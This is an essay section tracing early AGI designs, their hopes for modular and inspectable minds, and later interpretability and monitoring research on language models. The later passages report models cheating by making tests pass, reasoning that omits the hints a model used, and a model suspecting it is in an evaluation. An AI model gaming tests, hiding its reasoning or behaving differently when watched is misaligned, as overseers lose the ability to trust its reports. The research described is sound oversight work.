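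Eugene Leitl argued for evolution in his reply to Yudkowsky's announcement of his second blueprint in May 2000. He called it the only method of producing intelligence that certainly works, because it produced us. It had also produced small electronic circuits much more compact than an engineer's. In a well-known 1996 case, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that could tell two tones apart, and it stopped working properly when he disconnected parts that seemed to have no role. Leitl admitted that the method did not yet work for complicated tasks.

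Each of these systems did one kind of job. TD-Gammon could not explain its moves, and a dictation program could not interpret the letters it transcribed. On this evidence, it was fair to call the methods generic but not general, though concluding that they would stay that way was a much bolder step.

### Is association enough?

Emmanuel Charpentier, a member of the same mailing list, defended neural networks in September 1998. He thought the brain works by association, and that a person's character consists of all the associations the brain holds. Yudkowsky answered that flatworms' brains are neural nets, while human brains "use more powerful principles". He made the same point four years later with his comparison to the earthworm.

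Charpentier admitted that existing networks were not very like people, but said that with many more layers and more kinds of connection, they could "code just about anything". Yudkowsky replied the next day that a brain is built on neurons only in the sense that a spreadsheet is built on silicon atoms, so knowing the material does not tell anyone what the program does. He guessed that one part of the brain, the cerebellum, works by finding arrangements that satisfy many constraints, and said he knew of no neural network that did this. Researchers had used networks for similar purposes since the 1980s, and Yudkowsky's 2002 paper mentions one kind, the Hopfield network.

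He concluded that programmers would have to supply memory, abstract thought and self-awareness deliberately, because "they will not appear unless we summon them". He was repeating his complaint about physics envy, this time with association as the single principle.

The spreadsheet comparison is sound, but it supports Charpentier's view just as well. If neurons can run many kinds of program, a network need not be limited to simple association. Mathematicians had proved in 1989 that a large enough network with one middle layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, but they had not shown that training would find the right connections. It was still unknown whether training could produce abstract thought or people had to program it. Neither man had evidence on this, and Yudkowsky was too confident.

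Goertzel had a different reason for thinking an ordinary network would not be enough. In 1986, as a student at New York University, he took a course on the mathematics of the neuron and asked how large numbers of neurons produce thoughts. The lecturer said nobody knew yet. The neural-network programs he read about later did not produce the kind of thinking he wanted. He first suspected that their units were too unlike real neurons, but then decided that their arrangement mattered more.

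Goertzel pointed to the cortex, where neurons form layers and large cells connect distant areas. He identified the layers with the hierarchy in his dual network and the long connections with its web of associations, and he hoped to give his artificial brain a similar structure. He was right that a network's arrangement matters, since some kinds of network learn language far better than others, but the arrangement that worked best did not come from the anatomy of the cortex.

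### Red lemons and red squares

Yudkowsky also used his example of the red lemon to argue about what generic networks could learn. Recognising red is easy for them because the visual system has already extracted colour. He called such ideas "surface concepts".

He thought it would be much harder to train a network to turn an imagined lemon red, because there was no obvious way to score the result. If the engineer rewarded whatever a red detector rated highest, the network might produce a flat red patch or retrieve some other red object from memory.

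He was right to worry about such a score. In 2014 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that an object-recognition network would label with high confidence. Many of the results looked to people like static or abstract patterns, yet the network labelled them as particular animals or objects with more than 99 per cent confidence.

Engineers solved the problem by giving networks a different task. In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, a network that had learned from captioned pictures to predict a picture piece by piece from its caption. Red things in photographs also have curves, shadows and texture, so a network has to include these details to predict photographs well. One of OpenAI's examples was an armchair in the shape of an avocado, which is very similar to Yudkowsky's triangular light bulb. Nobody had designed a concept of "avocado" or "armchair" for the program.

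Yudkowsky's other examples concern concepts that go beyond surface features. He imagines an AI playing a game in which it has to find the objects that open a lock. If all the keys are red, it can notice that their colours are similar. But a method that checks one feature at a time will miss a rule that combines two. Suppose the keys are red squares and green circles, while red circles and green squares do nothing. Half the keys are red, but so are half the other objects, so neither colour nor shape alone helps to identify a key.

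Sometimes the important feature is not in the input. In one of Yudkowsky's puzzles, the task is to find what "hcfrb", "yhumd", "exbvb" and "gxqrc" have in common that "qiqa", "rvm" and "ndaxfw" lack. Each of the first four has five letters. A system that perceives letters but not numbers has to find a way to perceive the number of letters before it can pay attention to it. He expected a good design to include several methods of forming concepts.

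Networks could already do some of this. Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that a network with only one layer of adjustable connections cannot learn a rule like the one about squares and circles. By the mid-1980s, researchers were using back-propagation to train networks with middle layers, whose units can learn to detect combinations. In 2001 Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported on a network trained to predict strings such as *aaabbb*, with equal numbers of each letter. It learned to count well enough to handle strings far longer than those it was trained on. These were toy problems, but they showed that a network could find features that nobody had given it.

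### Too little computing power

Limited computing power was the designers' best reason for not relying on learning. Goertzel said in 2001 that hardware was only "barely adequate" for a complete AI. Yudkowsky thought that a background search for similarities might by itself take a large share of an AI's computing power. He suggested letting remote machines search for hints while the main system checked them, since a false hint would do no harm.

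Communication was another difficulty, because a neural network spread over many PCs would spend much of its time waiting for signals. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 150 metres a second. Even at the top rate of 200 firings a second, a signal can travel 75 centimetres between firings, far enough to reach any part of the brain. In one cycle of a 2-gigahertz PC, even light travels only 15 centimetres.

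Goertzel and Goertzel blamed the standard design of computers, in which one processor works through instructions in order. Neural-network researchers had to use these machines to simulate a system whose parts all work at once. The Goertzels thought that AI based on logical rules might never have become important if parallel computers had become standard in the 1940s.

This was perceptive, because neural networks advanced quickly once researchers moved them to graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations at once. But these chips work much like the Cray that Goertzel had rejected. Many processors do the same operation at the same time, which suits neural networks very well.

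Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A PC doing two billion a second would have needed about five million years. The fastest computer of 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator, would have needed about 280 years even at its full measured speed. So nobody could have built GPT-3 when the blueprints appeared, and anyone who wanted general AI by 2010 had good reason to look for a method that needed less computation.

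But hand-designed minds needed a lot of computing power too, and Webmind was too slow to run all its own code. The shortage of computing power was also temporary. Yudkowsky relied on computers getting faster in his forecasts, but he did not ask what a generic learner might do with a hundred trillion times as many operations.

### What networks did better than ordinary code

Both men admired neural networks' tolerance of errors. Yudkowsky traced this tolerance to evolution. Every successful change to a genome began as a random mutation or a new combination of genes, so living things have a long history of surviving small changes. A programmer's code has no such history, although the thoughts that produced it do tolerate small changes.

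Goertzel gives an example from vision, where a single neuron that detects motion may be badly wrong about the direction, but the average of many is very accurate. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 neurons makes the typical error ten times smaller, so an error of 60 degrees becomes 6. He also mentions experiments in which researchers damaged a network that could read aloud. It kept reading, but made mistakes like those of people with dyslexia.

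Yudkowsky listed other things that networks do naturally, such as completing partial patterns and noticing similarities. Computers were better at exact calculation, perfect copying and recording each step. A neural network running on a digital computer already has some of the strengths of each, since it tolerates noise and engineers can copy it perfectly.

### Peter Voss's single network

One contributor to Goertzel and Pennachin's collection, Voss (2002), did put learning at the centre. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, he argued that the test of intelligence is how well a system acquires knowledge and skills, not how much it already has. He thought loading databases or writing skills by hand was largely a waste of time, because a general AI would learn these things itself.

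His company, Adaptive A.I. Inc., was building a prototype with virtual senses, ways of acting on a simulated world, and one central network for everything it learned. The network stored each experience as a pattern, a list of feature values. If a new pattern was close enough to an old one, the system merged them and shifted the stored values slightly. It deleted patterns that turned out not to matter. The network could also change shape, becoming denser where the data or the system's goals required more detail.

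In one planned test, the system would act as a security monitor. It would learn what a building normally looks like just by watching it, and a trainer would show it examples of minor disturbances. It would have to raise an alarm at anything else, and learn to look more closely when something seemed wrong. In another test, it would explore a maze full of moving objects. Voss admitted that programs had done such things many times, but his system was to do them all without being programmed for any of them. The prototype ran on a single PC and could process several complex patterns a second. Voss gave no scores for the tests.

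Voss thought Goertzel's Novamente was the closest project to his own, but criticised its hand-written methods of reasoning, which he expected to bring back the old problem of symbols without meaning. Voss wrote the section on rival projects with Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

Voss did not believe in a single principle either. His design had a set of engineered components, and he rejected evolution as a design method because nobody had a single measure of general intelligence to select for. But he thought abstract thought, language and logic needed only more elaborate use of the same abilities, with no further basic machinery. Yudkowsky held the opposite view, that each layer of a mind needs its own design.

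Voss was right to expect so much of learning, but wrong about how engineers would make it work. He wanted a system that learned continuously from its own senses, and complained that researchers paid too much attention to back-propagation, which did not suit that kind of learning. He wanted to reach the level of an animal before working on language, and he listed attempts to get conversation from "an isolated network of symbols" among the field's costly disappointments. But engineers trained the first successful language models by back-propagation, on a fixed network, with text collected in advance.

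### From deep learning to general systems

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics chips. Its five best guesses missed the correct label 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The network had about 60 million adjustable numbers, a thousand times as many as LeCun's digit reader, but it was the same kind of network and also learned by back-propagation. This result began the rapid spread of "deep learning", the training of networks with many layers.

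One could still hold Yudkowsky's view after that. The blog Slate Star Codex described an "engineer's perspective" in which sorting things into categories is one tool among many, like a program that proves theorems. A general AI would still need something else to use the tool.

Language models made this view much harder to defend. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of network behind most of them. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after being trained only to predict text. Yudkowsky had drawn the line between generic and general at whether one trained system could apply what it had learned to many different tasks.

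By late 2026 the leading general AI systems were all trained networks. In July, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* described how Anthropic's Claude had translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. In October OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus.

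The belief that a generic learner could not go far was therefore wrong. So was Yudkowsky's claim that abstract thought would not appear unless programmers put it in. He was closer to the truth about memory, since engineers usually give a language model separate storage for notes it keeps between tasks. People also design the networks and choose the training data, and most of the text was written by people who already had the abilities in question.

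Structure can form during training, so the success of training does not settle how much structure a mind needs. A network might develop specialized parts, or layers of concepts like those in Yudkowsky's design, without anyone planning them. It might also reach the same answers in a way that no design described. Researchers have to examine the network's internal workings to find out which happened, because they cannot infer it from performance alone.

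## The expectation of modular minds that can be inspected

Yudkowsky and Goertzel expected an AI's makers to be able to read much of what went on inside it, because they would have designed its parts. They thought no one would have to examine the finished system from the outside to find out how it worked. Yudkowsky also expected the AI to inspect its own workings, because a seed AI has to understand its design before it can improve it.

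### From separate parts to a readable mind

Neither man wrote this down as a formal argument, but their plans imply one:

1. Intelligence consists of specialized parts.
2. Programmers specify those parts.
3. The system stores what it learns in pieces that it can take apart.
4. Therefore, the makers can read the mind, and the mind can read and revise itself.

Each premise rests on earlier work. Tooby and Cosmides gave Yudkowsky his main reason to expect specialized parts. Marr had described what vision does without starting from neurons, which suggested that programmers could write such descriptions for other parts of the mind. Yudkowsky took the idea that learned material comes in pieces mostly from Eurisko, which kept its heuristics in small labelled slots, and from Copycat, whose correspondences he had used to build the number five out of separate conditions.

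In a mailing-list post of July 1999, Yudkowsky explained how separate modules would help an AI improve itself. One module would analyse causes, another would combine designs, and several would contribute to improving code. The AI could see how well each module performed and work on the weakest. In his Eurisko-style example, applying the heuristic "Examine nearby cases" to "Investigate extreme cases" produces "Investigate cases close to extremes". Anyone can see what changed and why the new heuristic might be useful.

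*Creating Friendly AI* adds that an AI could record one of its modules at work, play the recording back in slow motion and trace the causes of a thought. People cannot do this. Yudkowsky writes in the 2002 paper that you can remember a birthday party but not your hippocampus (a brain area needed for new memories) encoding it. The human mind was therefore already an example of a mind made of specialized parts that its owner could not inspect, but he expected an AI to be different because it would have access to its own code.

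The argument also has a gap, because someone who knows what every part does may still not know what the parts will do together. Yudkowsky came close to this point in October 2002, when a correspondent argued that people can understand anything that divides into manageable chunks, given enough paper and patience. Yudkowsky replied that the systems people can divide this way are "a tiny subset" of those that divide into chunks at all. Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, generally agreed.

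If Yudkowsky was right, a self-improving AI could easily redesign itself into something its makers could no longer understand, and it would stay understandable only if it had a reason to.

### Safety proposals that depend on readable goals

*Creating Friendly AI* tries to give that reason. Its proposals depend heavily on goals that both the programmers and the AI can read. Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years.

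The AI would have a single top-level goal, "Friendliness", which roughly means benefiting people and not harming them. Everything else would matter only as a means to that goal. Suppose an outcome is worth 100 units and the AI predicts that a better memory would give it a 20 per cent chance of reaching that outcome. The better memory is then worth 20 units. If the predicted chance fell to zero, the better memory would be worth nothing.

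Yudkowsky wanted the links between an AI's goals to match the programmers' own reasons. If they wanted a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself, he thought they should write down why, which is that a more capable Friendly AI could later do more good. He preferred this to the shortcut of making self-improvement a separate goal with a high value. A programmer could then pick any activity and follow the links upward to see what it was for.

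The programmers would also correct the AI's beliefs by typing statements to it, and he works through the probabilities. A young AI thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects a programmer to say so in 90 per cent of cases if it is true, but in only one case in 10,000 if it is false. Out of 100,000 possible worlds:

- curiosity leads to discoveries in 10,000, and the programmer says so in 9,000 of these;
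- it does not in 90,000, and the programmer wrongly says that it does in 9 of these.

When the AI reads the statement, it can rule out all the other worlds. The probability that curiosity leads to discoveries is now

9,000 / (9,000 + 9) = 99.9 per cent.

One sentence from a programmer almost settles the matter, mostly because the AI is confident that programmers rarely say false things. Yudkowsky admitted that this confidence would itself come from the programmers, which he called "an unfortunate circularity", but he pointed out that the AI could test how reliable they were.

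Programmers also have to know when a correction is needed. In his scheme, they would observe the AI, work out what it took Friendliness to mean, compare that with their own understanding and change whatever was wrong. Concealment would break this cycle, so he proposed a rule against hiding actions or thoughts from the programmers. The AI was supposed to accept the rule for its own reasons. If all it knew about a future version of itself was that it thought concealment was justified, the most likely explanation would be that something had gone wrong with that version.

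As a further safeguard, he described a "flight recorder", which would store every input with its exact timing so that investigators could reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment and examine it with tools developed later. This would take a great deal of resources. Checking the whole life of a three-year-old AI might take three years, and people would have to write the analysis tools without the AI's help. A less demanding version was a log, in which a subsystem would summarize the AI's thoughts in readable form and write the summaries to storage that the AI could not alter. He warned that the log would help only if the important thoughts were visible at the level it recorded and people could recognize them.

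The document itself reveals a weakness in the proposals. In the passage on the flight recorder, Yudkowsky lists concepts, memories and neural networks as examples of "non-human-readable material", yet the AI would build its goals out of concepts. He says that a box labelled "Fulfill user requests" in one of his diagrams might stand for a complex of memories and experiences. A programmer could read the label and follow the arrows without knowing what the AI would count as fulfilling a request. His renaming test was meant to expose the same reliance on labels in Cyc.

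### Modular, designed and inspectable are different properties

Real systems combine modularity, design and inspectability in different ways, but the argument treats these properties as if they always occurred together. A system is modular if one can describe its parts separately. It is designed if people specified those parts. It is inspectable if its makers, or the system itself, can find out what the parts do and what beliefs and goals the system has.

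| System | Does it have separate parts? | Did people design them? | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copycat | Yes | Yes | Yes, step by step, if someone records the run |
| Webmind | Yes | The types, but not each node and link | Each part, but not easily what the parts mean together |
| Human brain | To some extent | No | Very little |
| Language model | To some extent | Only the overall structure | Every number, but only some of what the numbers do |

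Hofstadter and Mitchell chose all of Copycat's concepts and wrote all its codelets. They could print a record of a run, as they did for the *xyz* puzzle, and explain how the program had reached its answer. But they could not predict the next answer from the code, so Mitchell had to run the program a thousand times to see how often each answer appeared. This is a serious limitation for safety, because someone who watches 100 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a strange behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

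Webmind is a harder case, because it was difficult to inspect even after the fact. Goertzel wrote that faults in such a system are hard to find because what any one part means depends mostly on how it works with the rest, even though his description of a "mind OS" running "mind modules" sounds like an ordinary, well-organized program. A programmer could open the node for "cat" and read the strength of every link, but finding out what the node contributed to an answer would also require knowing what its neighbours were doing, and their neighbours too.

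The plan for Webmind included ways to inspect the program. A component called the TimeServer would keep a complete record of what the program perceived and did. The first full version was supposed to report on its own state, adjust its settings based on those reports, and write its conclusions in simple English or in the formal language KNOW. But Goertzel described the self as "a poorly grounded pattern in the mind's own past", meaning that a mind has forgotten most of the experiences behind its picture of itself. A system with such a self could describe it inaccurately without meaning to deceive.

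In one sense a language model is the most open of these systems. Engineers can look at every number in it, save a copy, and run it again on the same input. They have much of what Yudkowsky wanted from a flight recorder, but they do not know what most of the record means.

A seed AI built as a language model would also learn almost nothing about its own beliefs from reading its source code. Andrej Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT defines and trains a version of GPT-2, an early language model, in only about 600 lines. Nearly everything the trained network has learned is in its 124 million adjustable numbers.

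### How Yudkowsky and Goertzel revised their views

In July 2006 Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, questioned Yudkowsky about the 2002 paper. Baum suspected that the top level of any intelligent system has to be simple, and saw no real difference between a seed AI and the way people already improve their thinking through culture. Yudkowsky answered that people can change only the parts of their minds they can reach. They cannot, for example, think their neurons into running at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200. He argued that self-improvement becomes more powerful the deeper a mind can reach into itself, even in a system without levels. He no longer thought a seed AI needed separate levels, but he still thought it needed access to its own workings.

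In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a 2008 blog essay, Yudkowsky admitted that his AI design had stayed too close to the human mind. Emil Gilliam had made this criticism in 2002, after reading the draft of *Levels of Organization*. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would probably be too difficult, because engineers would not understand it while building it. By 2008 he considered this an excuse. He wrote that people who really understand something can usually rearrange it, and that people suppose a flying machine needs feathers when they do not understand flight.

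Both his reply and his later criticism of it assume that engineers have to understand a mind to build one. But the makers of language models needed to understand only how to train the network.

The essay also describes how he came to think of intelligence as "optimization", a process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He still divided this process into parts, but only two were essential: a model that predicts the results of actions, and a function that rates how good each result is. This is much less structure than the five layers of 2002. It still keeps knowledge separate from goals, whereas nobody writes a separate list of goals into a language model.

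His most damaging admission is about a goal system he had designed in 1997. It took him six years to notice that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species" by turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools that nobody would use. He had written the goals himself, so they were not hidden in a network, but being able to read a system's goals is evidently not enough if the reader doesn't work out what they would lead to.

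Yudkowsky later called the numbers inside trained networks "giant inscrutable matrices". In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a review in Lawfare, they trace much of the danger to modern AI systems being "grown, not crafted". Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that making one is a bit like growing an organism, and that the resulting systems do things nobody asked for. The Spectator reports their view that no one understands the inner workings of today's systems, and notes that Yudkowsky started out trying to build AI.

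In 2001 Yudkowsky expected people to be able to read an AI because they would design its parts. In 2025 he and Soares argued the opposite, that people could not read AIs because they had not designed the parts. That does not follow, since people might learn to read something they did not design, as biologists do. Experiments are needed to show how far they have succeeded with AI.

Goertzel went on designing minds part by part. In OpenCog, several kinds of learning and reasoning share one store of knowledge, and each is supposed to help when another gets stuck. He calls this "cognitive synergy". As in Webmind, it makes the parts hard to judge separately. In OpenCog Hyperon, programs sit in the same store as other knowledge, so the system can examine and rewrite them.

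In 2012 Goertzel and Joel Pitt recommended stable, hierarchical goal systems for general AI, much as Yudkowsky had in 2001. They also wanted self-improvement to start slowly, with plenty of human involvement. In a 2023 paper on language models, Goertzel argued that improving these models step by step was not a practical route to human-level AI, though they might become parts of a larger system. Such a system would have some modules whose internal workings nobody specified, and its makers would have the same trouble inspecting them.

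### Specialized parts and circuits in trained networks

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used the same test on 18 language models to find the units that responded most strongly to real sentences. Switching off these units badly impaired the models' language abilities, but switching off randomly chosen units did not.

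This supports the premise that intelligence has specialized parts, at least for language, although training produced them rather than a programmer. The evidence was weaker for other abilities. Some of the models had specialized units for reasoning or for thinking about other people, but they differed a good deal. If every mind needed Yudkowsky's layers, one would expect the models to be more alike.

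A reader of *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, the essay on learned and evolved modules, pointed out that when engineers train the same network twice from different random starting points, its units specialize in different ways. Researchers who have mapped one network may therefore have to start again with the next.

They also cannot simply label the units, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic addressed this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million "features", each of which tends to stand for one recognizable thing, such as Texas. They could then trace which features influenced which others for a given prompt.

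In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had worked out the state as a separate step. Replacing features in this way is also the kind of change Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be able to make in its own thoughts.

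In another prompt, the model had to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another found its last digit, using what amounts to a memorized table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they gave 95. Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea of adding by lookup table, but the model had learned to use a small one, since there are only 100 pairs of final digits. Some of the same features were active when the model worked out the year a journal volume had appeared, so they served more than one task.

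These results show that researchers can read parts of a mind that nobody designed in detail, so it is too strong to say that no one understands anything inside it. But the results don't show that anyone can read the whole. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even a short prompt could take hours of work. The second network also only imitated the first and did not capture everything it did. A researcher can use the method to find out how a model named a capital city, but to show that the model has no dangerous goal, they would have to rule one out in all the parts they had not traced.

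Engineers can also make a network easier to read before they train it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of the connections in small language models to be zero. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was about a sixteenth the size of the equivalent circuit in an ordinary model, and people could follow it.

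Gao and his colleagues limited how the network's parts could connect without specifying the parts themselves, and this was enough to make the network more readable. But the models became less capable for their size, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of working connections, while GPT-3 had thousands of times as many.

### Can models read themselves?

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. This was a good explanation of addition, but it didn't describe what had happened inside the model. During training, the model had presumably learned to explain sums from what people write about them, and learned separately to do them.

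Lindsey (2025) looked for more accurate self-knowledge in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He first recorded the model's activity pattern for a concept, for example by comparing a text in capital letters with the same text in ordinary letters. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

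Guessing alone would not have produced this result, so the model had some access to its own state. But it missed about four in five injections, and recognizing a planted concept is far easier than finding and repairing a fault. Yudkowsky's seed AI would have needed much better self-knowledge. Current models can help write and test the programs that train their successors, but mostly as an outside engineer would.

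The closest thing to Yudkowsky's readable log is the text that many models write while working on a problem, before they answer. The model uses this text to keep track of intermediate steps, so a long calculation is likely to leave some text that people can read.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested how much reading a model's reasoning helps to detect cheating. The model they were training on programming tasks sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught about 60 per cent of the cases of two common kinds of cheating when it could see only the first model's actions, and about 95 per cent when it could also read the reasoning. The researchers advised developers not to train models to produce acceptable-looking reasoning, because the text may then stop showing what the model intends.

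The reasoning can be incomplete even without such training. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. A model can follow a hint without writing out any steps, which may explain why following hints left less evidence than cheating on a long programming task.

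Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 that his own log would have this limit. The limit makes reasoning text better for catching misbehaviour than for ruling it out.

Monitoring will not necessarily become easier as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use if the model suspects that it is being tested.

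Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid this problem by building an AI that wanted its makers to see its faults and so had no reason to behave differently when it thought someone was watching. But he expected programmers to write that goal into the AI and read it back. The makers of a trained model can only encourage such a goal through training, and must judge whether it is there from the same tests, reasoning text and partial traces.
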